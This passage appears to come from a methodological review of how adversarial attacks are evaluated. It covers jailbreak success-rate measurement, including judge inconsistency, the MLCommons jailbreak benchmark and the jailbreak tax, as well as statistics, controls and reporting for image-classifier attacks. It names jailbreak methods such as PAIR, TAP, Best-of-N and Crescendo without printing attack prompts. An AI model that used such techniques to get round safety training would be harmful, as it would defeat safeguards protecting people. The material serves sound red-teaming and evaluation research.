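The judge also adds randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much the success rate depends on the judge and on other settings that papers often leave out. They ran four attacks on five open models, with five random seeds (starting points for the random choices) per attack. Of the four attacks, Best-of-N tries random variations of a request, PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite it, and Crescendo spreads it over several turns of conversation. Two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise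 harmful text, served as judges.

The researchers count a prompt as a success only if the judge returns k harmful verdicts in a row:

CAS = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_k

CAS stands for "consistency for attack success". Each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 for a safe one, so one safe verdict makes the product 0. The success rate is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1.

| Change | Effect on the success rate |
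|---|---|
| Require ten harmful verdicts instead of one | falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Raise the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 | falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Require ten harmful verdicts instead of one while searching for a prompt | rises by 12 to 30 points |
| Raise the victim's temperature from 0 to 1 | changes by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Change the random seed | changes by up to 20 points in most cases |

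The 54-point change is a fall from 86% to 32% for Crescendo, although the paper's introduction describes it as inflation.

When the judge's temperature was 0, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as requiring one, so the fall in the first row comes entirely from the judge. This also suggests that all ten verdicts concerned the same saved answer, because the victim would probably have refused some of the time if it had written ten new ones. As applied here, the rule tests whether the judge is consistent and provides little evidence of whether the prompt works reliably.

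Requiring a judge to label an answer harmful ten times in a row can also discard real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority vote would keep nearly all of these answers and still reduce the noise.

It is unclear how many prompts the study used. The main text mentions a set of 10, but the appendix calculates its confidence intervals from 1,000. With five seeds, that means either 50 or 5,000 runs. A success rate of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89% with 50 runs, and 79% to 81% with 5,000. The rates the paper gives for individual attacks (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all multiples of 2%, which is what 50 runs would produce. If there were only 50 runs, many of the smaller effects in the table could be due to chance.

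PAIR beat TAP, and TAP beat Best-of-N, however many verdicts the researchers required. They conclude that rankings hold regardless of the number. One ordering of three attacks is weak evidence for that, and the invented attacks above show that a ranking can reverse when the victim answers again on each try.

Setting the victim model's temperature to 0 doesn't always remove its randomness. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two commercial models at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%.

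### One attack, many settings

A paper that tries several settings of a jailbreak will often report only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures:

variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

union coverage = requests on which at least one setting succeeds / all requests

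They tested nine settings of PAIR and 36 settings of an attack that encodes the request, using 100 harmful requests.

| Attack and victim | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
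| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The last row shows why this might matter to a defender. Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly safe against the best single setting, but an attacker who tried all 36 settings would succeed on 43 of the 100 requests.

Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which settings the researcher includes. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 settings never worked. Leaving them out raises the mean to 8.1% and lowers the sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.52, although the attack is the same. PAIR's nine settings combine three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. An attacker who can run three rounds has no reason to stop after one. Counting only the three-round settings on Mistral-7B lowers the sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.14.

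Union coverage can rise just because more settings mean more tries. PAIR's three-round settings succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests separately and on 88% together. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that different settings work on different requests. But three runs of the best setting would cover 97% of the requests if each run had an independent 69% chance on every request, and 69% if every run succeeded on the same requests. The observed 88% lies between the two, so we can't tell whether using different settings helped without running the best setting three times.

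### Comparing each attack with the plain request

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, measures each victim with and without an attack. MLCommons is an organisation that develops shared benchmarks for AI. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, on eight open models. They sent each request unaltered, then sent versions altered by jailbreaks. They ran twelve jailbreaks and left one out of the results because the judge couldn't assess it properly. Their main measure is:

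resilience gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

Under attack, the share of harmful answers rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. If every model counts equally, the average increase for the five larger ones must have been about zero. Three of those five gave fewer harmful answers under attack than without one.

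Unaltered requests, the baseline, got harmful answers 11% of the time. Attacks that put the request in a fictional or structured frame had average success rates of 33% to 36%. Most of the other categories, including those that only altered the wording or encoding, had rates of 12% to 15%, so they seem to have added very little to the baseline.

The effect of attacks also seems to differ between categories of harm. Under attack, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The rates under attack are almost equal, but the attacks account for nearly all of the harmful answers on violent crime and apparently none of those on sexual content. The baselines are imprecise, though, since 1.56% is only three answers from eight models given 24 requests each.

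Like a drop in accuracy, the gap is a net figure. If an attack adds harmful answers on 15 of 100 requests but removes them on 7 others, the gap is 8 points. The benchmark's paired design would let researchers report the added and removed answers separately.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. The model may refuse because it recognises the jailbreak, it may fail to understand the altered request, or the judge may fail to understand the answer. Only the first is a sign of a safer model, and the benchmark can't yet distinguish them.

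Each model also gets a grade based on the ratio of its rate of harmful answers to that of a reference model. Half the reference rate or less is "very good", and three times the reference rate or more is "poor". The top grade, "excellent", requires an absolute rate of at most 0.1%. The grades partly cancel errors that the judge makes equally often on every model, but not errors that it makes more often on some models.

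### When the judge is wrong

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

measured rate = t · α + f · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In the paper's example, two victim models are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both. The values of t and f follow from the paper's figures.

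| | Victim 1 | Victim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers flagged (t) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers flagged (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point difference comes entirely from the kinds of error the judge makes. Such errors can also create a difference between two attacks on the same victim. An attack that confuses the victim may produce rambling answers that judges often mistake for harmful ones, which would make the attack seem more successful than it is. A paper should therefore report t and f separately for each attack.

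With known error rates, an evaluator can turn the formula around to estimate the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

This doesn't work for the MLCommons results. When Maple, Yucel and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, it missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, even if none were harmful. But it flagged only 11.08% and 18.65% of the benchmark's answers, so the formula gives true rates below zero. The judge must have flagged harmless answers far less often on the benchmark than in the check, which used 859 answers to only 15 requests. We therefore don't know its error rates on the benchmark, or whether they differed between plain and attacked requests.

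### How harmful is the answer?

Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a success can make a jailbreak look stronger than it is, because a yes-or-no verdict gives a vague reply the same credit as a detailed plan. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to separate the two. It scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is.

The MLCommons benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization is high if the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and enablement is high if it gives information that would help someone carry out the act. An answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, while one that praises the crime without useful detail would score the reverse. In most categories a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so both attacks count as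 successful, although only the first answer gives practical help.

Nine people who rated the same 40 answers agreed less on the finer scores (0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement) than on the final verdict (0.88). One person labelled the other answers used to check the judge. The published results use only the final verdicts, so they can't show whether one kind of attack produces more useful answers than another.

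### Does the jailbreak make the model worse?

A jailbroken model may answer in detail and still be wrong. Few evaluators can check whether instructions for a serious crime would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics whose answers are known. They then used eight jailbreaks to get answers and measured the share of the model's ability that was lost:

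jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

On school mathematics problems, PAIR had a tax of up to 91% against Llama 3.1 70B. The model's original accuracy was 93.9%, which implies that only about 8% of its answers were still right. Other jailbreaks had almost no tax, and the tax had no clear relation to the success rate. An instruction that cancelled the order to refuse restored the model's full ability, so the jailbreaks caused the loss, rather than the training or instructions that made the model refuse.

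PAIR rewrites the request, and the model might have given wrong answers because the question had changed, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version of PAIR told not to change the question. In another experiment, they reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse. As a control, they also reworded the problems to mention things like unicorns and kept only those the model still solved. Jailbreaks lowered the model's accuracy on the alarming versions by up to 26%.

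Combining success and accuracy can reverse a ranking based on success alone. If one jailbreak gets answers to 95% of questions but only 10% of those answers are correct, it gets correct answers to 9.5% of the questions. Another that gets answers to only half the questions, but with 90% accuracy, gets correct answers to 45%. As with confidence, a fair comparison of two jailbreak taxes uses only questions that the model answered under both attacks.

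Nikolić and colleagues found that more capable models didn't have a lower tax. A newer paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite in tests of Anthropic's own models. The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. A tax measured on an older or weaker model may therefore greatly overstate the loss on a current one.

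### How much does a success cost?

For attacks on images, evaluators can measure compute by counting passes through the model under attack. A jailbreak may also use a second model to rewrite the request and a judge to check each answer, and long prompts take more compute than short ones. Measurements of a jailbreak's compute should include all of this.

Suppose one attack uses a single call and works 10% of the time, and another spends ten calls refining its prompt and works 50% of the time. With ten calls, the first attack succeeds at least once 65% of the time, provided that its tries are independent and someone can recognise a success. Plotting success against the total number of calls would show this, whereas the original success rates make the second attack look five times as good. Published tests can allow a very large number of tries. For example, Monteuuis and colleagues allowed Best-of-N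 up to 10,000 variations per run.

Measuring a low success rate takes many tries. An attack that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so an evaluator who sees no success in 100 tries can't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives formulas for such rare events, on the grounds that earlier critiques of success rates didn't calculate how much evidence was missing.

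### Comparing attacks inside the model

All these studies compare jailbreaks by what the victim model writes. Two jailbreaks with the same success rate, harm and cost could still work differently inside the model, and none of the measures above would show this.

The internal measures used for image classifiers need some changes before they can be used on language models. Each pixel in an altered image corresponds to the pixel in the same place in the original, but a jailbreak usually makes the prompt longer, so words at the same position in the two prompts may not correspond. An evaluator can instead compare activations just before the attacked model starts its answer.

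Even then, a long and unusual prompt will change many activations whatever it asks for. A good control is to apply the same jailbreak to harmless requests. Suppose the evaluator finds a direction in one layer's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and measures how far each prompt lies along it. These numbers are invented:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
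| No jailbreak | 5 | 1 |
| Jailbreak A | 2 | 1 |
| Jailbreak B | 5 | 1 |

Jailbreak A makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one in this layer, but jailbreak B does not, so B must work in some other way.

This is still only a correlation. To test whether the link is causal, as with image classifiers, the evaluator could move the activations under jailbreak A from 2 back to 5 and check whether the victim now refuses, using random changes of the same size as a control. Applying the shift from 2 to 5 on harmless requests as well would show whether it makes the victim refuse everything.

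## How should a comparison be designed, controlled and reported?

Many comparisons go wrong because the attacks differ in something besides the property under study. For example, Puccetti and colleagues gave BIM and PGD different budgets, and in one published comparison of jailbreaks, one method got 392 tries per request while the other got one. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by writing down the claim they want to test before they run anything, because the claim determines what the attacks must have in common.

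| Claim | Hold equal | Then measure |
|---|---|---|
| A is stronger than B | images, victim, norm, budget, computing, tuning | success rate, ideally at every budget |
| A is cheaper | images, victim, norm, budget, tuning, success rate | passes or queries |
| A is less visible | images, victim, computing, tuning, success rate | how often people notice the change |
| A uses a different mechanism | images, victim, perturbation size, wrong label, confidence | layers, neurons or regions |

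The evaluator has to compare the passes that each attack needs to reach the same success rate. Suppose attack A fools 60% of the images with 100 passes per image, and attack B fools 90% with 500. B may still be more efficient than A, because it could have reached 60% after only 80 passes per image.

Giving two attacks the same setting doesn't always make the comparison fair. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* set CW's confidence parameter to zero to make it comparable to the other attacks. But an attack like PGD has no such parameter and can go far past the decision boundary, so CW may have produced errors with lower confidence than the other attacks did. The paper recommends high confidence when testing a model against transfer attacks, because the errors then transfer better, so setting the parameter to zero could have made CW look worse.

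Whether to match attacks on confidence depends on the claim. An attacker who only wants errors that transfer doesn't care whether they come from higher confidence or a better direction, so comparing attacks at the same budget is enough. But a researcher who claims that one attack finds better directions has to match confidence, because that attack could otherwise win just by producing errors with higher confidence.

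An evaluator should, where possible, adapt each attack to the norm used in the comparison. Carlini objects that DEEPSEC measured every attack in every norm, although each attack was designed to minimise only one. But attacks built for another norm aren't always worse. When Sheatsley and colleagues measured perturbation size with the L2 norm, attacks built for L-infinity were better than those built for L2 in 21 of 42 comparisons.

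### Equal effort on settings

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that different settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude, so tuning one attack more carefully than another can decide which one appears stronger.

Tuning on the test images also inflates the result by chance. Suppose every setting of an attack has a true success rate of 80%, and the evaluator tests 20 settings on 100 images each. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and if they vary independently, the best of the 20 will be around 87%. An equally good attack with only one setting would look about 7 points worse. Using the same images for all the settings reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

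The evaluator can prevent this by choosing settings on separate images and giving each attack the same number of trials. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attacks models that make predictions from tables of data. It goes further by fixing the settings of all eight attacks before evaluating any model.

A new attack should have to beat the best existing attack of its own kind. When Wang and colleagues ran transfer attacks under common settings, several newer gradient-based attacks did no better than an older one, VMI-FGSM. They found the same pattern among attacks that compute gradients on transformed copies of the image, and they attribute it to papers omitting relevant baselines. Some of these papers compared their attacks only with gradient-based ones, which are often weaker.

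### Controls for internal measures

Comparing attacks by their effects inside the network requires more controls than comparing their success rates. One control is random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation, but size depends on the norm used. For example, Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm as an FGSM perturbation has a larger L-infinity norm. One solution is to move the attack's pixel changes to random positions, which preserves the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms as long as no pixel leaves its valid range.

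Failed attacks help separate the effects of the attack from those of the error it causes, as in Kulkarni and Weng's study. But the attack usually fails on harder images, so a simple comparison of successes and failures also compares easier images with harder ones. A better control is to run the attack on each image from several random starting points and use the images on which only some runs succeed. This keeps the image, victim and budget the same for both outcomes.

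A difference between two attacks may also be an accident of one network's training. If attack A disturbs layer 10 more than attack B, the evaluator should retrain the network several times from different random starting weights and check whether the difference recurs. When measuring effects on neurons, the evaluator has to compare the two attacks within each network before averaging the results, because neurons don't correspond across separately trained networks.

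The victims should include both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Sheatsley and colleagues compared attacks that maximise cross-entropy, the usual training loss, with attacks that use the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy was better in about 51% of pairs against ordinary models and 96% against adversarially trained ones. They suggest this is partly because the adversarially trained models were trained on cross-entropy. But most design choices mattered about equally on both kinds of model. Only 334 of the 1,690 comparisons changed by 10 points or more between the two.

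Other defences can also reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues tested DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, and TIM, which smooths the gradient. Against the undefended VGG-16, DIM scored 71.0% and TIM 57.9%. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with an image generator, DIM scored 19.9% and TIM 32.3%.

### Which images should count?

Researchers often measure confidence, visibility or internal changes only on the images where an attack succeeded. If two attacks succeed on different images, these measurements can differ for reasons unrelated to how the attacks work.

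Suppose half of 1,000 images are easy to attack and half are hard. Attacks A and B both change a layer by 0.2 on the easy images. On the hard images, A changes it by 0.6 and B by 0.5. A fools the model on every image, but B fools it only on the easy ones.

| Images included | Average change under A | Average change under B |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own successes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Images that both attacks fooled | 0.20 | 0.20 |
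| All images | 0.40 | 0.35 |

On the images where both attacks succeeded, the two disturb the layer equally. Overall, A disturbs it slightly more because of the hard images, as the bottom row shows. The difference looks larger in the top row, where A appears to disturb the layer twice as much.

An evaluator should report the last two rows, the shared successes and the full set, together. The shared successes allow a fair comparison, but they are mostly easy images, and adding a weak attack to the study can leave only a small, unusual group. The full set avoids this selection but mixes successes with failures.

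Selecting the images introduces a similar bias before the attack. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) uses 5,000 ImageNet images that all its victims classify correctly, to keep their ordinary errors out of the comparison. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also requires such a shared set. But the set shrinks as researchers add victims. If ten victims were each right on 80% of images and their errors were independent, all ten would be right on only 11%. Real models tend to make mistakes on the same images, so the shared set would be larger, but it would still favour images that are easy to classify, which may also be harder to attack.

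*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks* reports the victim models' accuracy under attack instead of a success rate, partly because this makes it easier to add victims later. But if a new victim misclassifies some of the 5,000 original inputs, the evaluator also needs its accuracy before the attack.

### A paired test

Suppose attacks A and B each try to fool the same victim on the same 1,000 images, all of which it classifies correctly beforehand:

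| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 790 | 60 |
| A fails | 30 | 120 |

Attack A's success rate is 85% and attack B's is 82%. To judge whether chance could explain the 3-point gap, an evaluator can calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the attacks were equally strong.

A common test treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of images. The gap then has a standard error (its typical variation by chance) of:

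√(0.835 · 0.165 · 2 / 1,000) = 1.66 points

Here 0.835 is the average success rate. The gap is 1.81 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. Many researchers would conclude that the attacks might be equally strong.

But the attacks used the same images, and on 910 of them they had the same result. Those images tell us nothing about which attack is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 90. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these images would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test compares the difference between the two counts with their sum:

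(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

This gives a p-value of about 0.002, much stronger evidence that A is better on this victim. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, previously −0.3 to 6.3 points, also narrows to 1.1 to 4.9 points.

The success rates alone don't contain enough information for this test. If A alone had succeeded on 153 images, B alone on 123 and both on 697, the rates would still be 85% and 82%, but McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.07. Papers should therefore publish the four counts, or the result for every image.

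The counts also show that at least one of the attacks fools the victim on each of 880 images, so the victim's robust accuracy is 12% against both attacks, compared with 15% against A alone. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging a defence by this per-image figure.

### More images can't replace more victims

A p-value of 0.002 is evidence about one trained network and doesn't show that A is better against others with the same architecture. Suppose the evaluator trains that architecture five times and finds that A leads by 3, 5, −1, 2 and 1 points. The average lead is 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8. The interval is wide because the sample is only five networks, so testing each on a million images would hardly narrow it.

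Even if attack A beats attack B on all five victim models, this is fairly weak evidence that A is better. If the two attacks were equally likely to win on each model, one of them would win on all five about 6% of the time. With six models, this falls to 3%.

A study that compares architectures should test several networks of each type. If it attacks only one ResNet and one vision transformer, any difference in the results could come from the training data, the training method or chance. Comparing a robust network of one type with an ordinary network of another is especially misleading. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tests transfer between robust and ordinary models with the same architecture, so that a difference in robustness isn't mistaken for an effect of architecture.

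*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* applies this principle in its statistics. It first averages results over random seeds, leaving one paired difference per dataset. It then uses a bootstrap, resampling those differences many times to estimate how much their average could vary. Someone comparing attacks across victims could do the same with one difference per victim.

### Many tests and unstable rankings

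Comparing two attacks in each of a network's 50 layers means running 50 tests. Even if the attacks had identical effects, two or three tests would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness tests, applies it to 21 tests (seven configurations on three measures), giving a threshold of 0.05 / 21 = 0.0024. The correction must count the tests that a paper ran but didn't report.

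Sheatsley and colleagues applied a similar correction to their 1,690 comparisons of attack components, and 1,536 remained significant. But a tiny p-value doesn't mean a large advantage. Among attacks that don't use CW's substitution for keeping pixel values valid, cross-entropy was significantly better than CW's loss, yet it did better in only 61% of the pairs. The p-values may also be too small, because many pairs share datasets, victims and components, so they aren't independent.

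A ranking of many attacks needs a separate check of how much it depends on the benchmark's design. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which ranks language models by how well they resist attacks, changes one feature of its benchmark at a time, such as using three times as many attacks or scoring each model by the maximum instead of the mean. It then calculates the rank correlation between each new ranking and the original, and finds that the order mostly stays the same.

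An evaluator of attacks can do the same with different victims, budgets and images. However, the correlation can hide changes at the top. If the two best of 20 attacks swap places, the rank correlation is still above 0.99, so it is useful to also report how often each attack comes first.

### Is the attack working properly?

A fault in one attack can look like a real difference between two. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidance for people who test defences, but several of its checks can reveal faulty attacks:

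| What should happen | Likely problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| A larger budget never lowers the success rate | a fault in the attack |
| With no limit on size, the attack always succeeds | the attack gets stuck or has a bug |
| Many steps work better than one | a bad step size or a bug |
| Doubling the number of steps doesn't help | if it does help, the attack stopped too early |
| Attacks with gradients beat attacks without them | the victim hides its gradients |
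| Random search finds no errors that the attack missed | the attack could be stronger |

One suggestion for the random search is to try a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. The noise control for internal measures has a different purpose and needs noise of the same size as the attack, whether or not that noise causes an error.

These checks assume direct access to the victim. In transfer attacks, a single step can work better than ten, as FGSM did against VGG-16 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues also warn against following their list mechanically. They say a useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences don't pass them all.

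The errors continued after the guidance was published. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluates thirteen defences with attacks built for each one. The researchers read each defence's paper and code, guessed why it might fail, wrote a loss to exploit that weakness, and revised the loss after each attempt. According to Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, all thirteen defences appeared after the guidance, and their original evaluations still overstated their robustness.

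Pintor and colleagues turned common faults into six automatic warnings:

| Warning | When it appears | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the calculation fails | replace the faulty component with an approximation when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by at least 10% on average | average the loss over many random changes |
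| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a failure | return the best result |
| Incomplete optimisation | the loss was still improving at the end | use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | the altered input fools a surrogate but not the victim | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no limit on size | change the loss |

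The test for incomplete optimisation uses the lowest loss found so far, written L̂. (Pintor and colleagues define the loss so that the attack tries to lower it.) For an attack with n steps, it calculates:

D = |L̂ after n steps − L̂ after n − 10 steps| / (highest L̂ − lowest L̂)

The warning appears if D is at least 1%. For example, suppose the best loss falls from 5.0 at the start to 1.2 ten steps before the end and 1.0 at the end. The last ten steps account for 0.2 of the total drop of 4.0, so D is 5% and the attack needs more steps.

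The researchers tested the warnings on seven defences whose original evaluations were faulty or incomplete. After they repaired the evaluations, robust accuracy fell from 32–95% to at most 9%. No warning appeared on two models with sound evaluations. Each test used only 100 images, but drops this large can't be due to chance.

Their results also show how a fault can reverse a ranking of attacks. They ran APGD with two losses. The table gives the victim model's robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

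| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 3% | 68% |
| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% |

Defensive distillation makes the gradient of cross-entropy too small to compute reliably, while DLR avoids the problem by using only the logits. On the other two defences, the DLR version got stuck. An evaluator who tested only one defence could have concluded that either loss was far better, depending on which defence they chose. In all three cases, the weaker version triggered the warning for unconstrained failure.

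The warnings have limits. Pintor and colleagues found unconstrained failures on six published robust models and called all six evaluations unreliable. They tested this warning on ten images per model, and for one model the attack failed on only two. A failure shows that the attack can get stuck, but not how many more images a better attack would fool within the budget. Pintor and colleagues also note that an attack that triggers no warnings may still not be the strongest possible. In a study of transfer, a "transfer failure" may be a correct result.

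*Shared Vulnerabilities* mainly tests transfer with untargeted attacks at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, because larger changes may cause errors just by degrading the image. It also tests targeted attacks at 16/255, since degrading the image is unlikely to produce one particular label. Targeted attacks almost never succeed at 4/255, so testing them at that budget can't distinguish strong attacks from weak ones.

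### One score or several?

It is tempting to combine all the measures into one score. This is unnecessary when one attack dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Any set of positive weights will then rank it higher. In other cases, the weights can decide the winner. Suppose P fools the model on 90% of images and people notice 40% of its changes, while Q fools it on 80% and people notice 20%. A composite could be:

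score = w · success rate + (1 − w) · share of changes that people miss

When w rises from 0.5 to 0.8, P's score rises from 75 to 84, while Q's stays at 80. They tie when w is two thirds, and the data don't determine whether w should be above or below that value.

Measures with different units also need a common scale. One method gives the worst attack in the study 0 and the best 1 on each measure. The score then depends on which other attacks are in the study. Here are the results for P and Q with equal weights:

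| Third attack in the study | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Success 50%, people notice 42% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Success 78%, people notice 100% | 0.88 | 0.58 |

P and Q both dominate each of the two possible third attacks, but whether P or Q wins depends on which third attack is added to the comparison.

A composite score makes sense when its weights reflect real costs, such as the price of a query and the loss of an account. If those costs are uncertain, the evaluator can show the ranking for a range of weights, as Sheatsley and colleagues did for computing time. Internal measures don't belong in a composite score, because disturbing late layers is neither better nor worse than disturbing early ones.

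A table with one row per measure is therefore a better default. It also lets readers spot dominated attacks, though these may still be useful. In the example of 1,000 images, B has a lower success rate than A but fools the victim on 30 images that A misses, so a test of a defence should include both attacks.

### A model report

The table below continues that example with invented results for A and B. The victim is a ResNet-50, the L-infinity budget is 8/255, and each attack may use up to 1,000 passes per image. Unless marked otherwise, the results come from the first of five training runs.

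| Measure | Images | A | B | A minus B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1,000 | 85.0% | 82.0% | 3.0 points (1.1 to 4.9) |
| Success rate, average of five training runs | 1,000 per run | 84.0% | 82.0% | 2.0 points (−0.8 to 4.8) |
| Success rate on one adversarially trained victim | 1,000 | 42.0% | 45.0% | −3.0 points (−5.0 to −1.0) |
| Median passes | 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 600 (570 to 630) |
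| Median L2 size | 790 fooled by both | 11.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 (4.2 to 4.6) |
| Altered images that people flagged | 200 of the 790 | 35% | 20% | 15 points (7 to 23) |
| Median confidence in the wrong label | 790 fooled by both | 97% | 64% | 33 points (31 to 35) |
| Errors that survive JPEG compression | 790 fooled by both | 70% | 32% | 38 points (34 to 42) |

People also flagged 10% of the unaltered images, and the victim still classifies all 790 originals correctly after compression.

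A is stronger on this network, but the five training runs don't establish that it is stronger on ResNet-50s in general. B is stronger on the adversarially trained victim, uses a third as many passes and makes changes that are harder to see. A's errors persist more often after compression, perhaps because the victim is more confident in them.

The difference in confidence also means that the evaluator can't yet compare the attacks' layers or neurons fairly. After pushing B's images further until the victim is as confident as it is under A, the evaluator might find these overlaps between lists of the most affected 10% of neurons in a late layer:

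| Lists compared | Shared neurons |
|---|---|
| A on two halves of the images | 83% |
| B on two halves of the images | 79% |
| A and B | 48% |
| A and its own pixel changes, shuffled | 31% |
| B and its own pixel changes, shuffled | 29% |

Attacks A and B share fewer affected neurons than two measurements of the same attack do, so they seem to affect partly different neurons. Each attack also shares more affected neurons with the other than with noise. The evaluator would still have to restore those neurons' original activations to find out whether the changes in them cause the errors.

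Readers can check and reuse such a report if it also includes the following:

- the claim, and what the attacker knows, wants and may change
- how the evaluator chose the images, how many there were, and the victim's accuracy on them before the attack
- the numerator and denominator of every rate
- the victims' exact weights, training methods and image preprocessing
- the version of each attack's code, with its norm, budget, loss, number and size of steps, random starts and stopping rule
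- every setting tried for each attack, and the rule for choosing among them
- the cap on passes, the passes used, the runtime, the hardware and the batch size
- the results of the noise controls, basic checks and failure warnings
- the unit behind each interval (image, training run or architecture), the statistical test, and the number of tests
- for language models, the number of tries, the temperature and the judge's error rates for each attack

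Denominators need particular care because metrics with similar names can have different ones. The HEART library's guide *Evaluation Metrics* uses "robust performance" for results on all samples and "adversarial performance" for results on only the samples that the model got right before the attack. If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 images before an attack and on 200 of those 800 afterwards, and the attack corrects none of the model's errors, the model's robust accuracy is 20% (200 of 1,000) and its adversarial accuracy is 25% (200 of 800).

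Results from small samples should include raw counts as well as percentages. *Auto-ART* reports that one of its checks detected 11 of 12 known faults, or 92%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 100%. The percentage alone would make the result seem far more certain.

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their code and the exact trained models, ideally with a single command that runs the whole defence on an input. This can save a lot of work. When some of them tested published defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Releasing the altered images and the result for each one would help even more with comparing attacks, because other researchers could change the denominator, run a paired test or add a measure without repeating the attacks.
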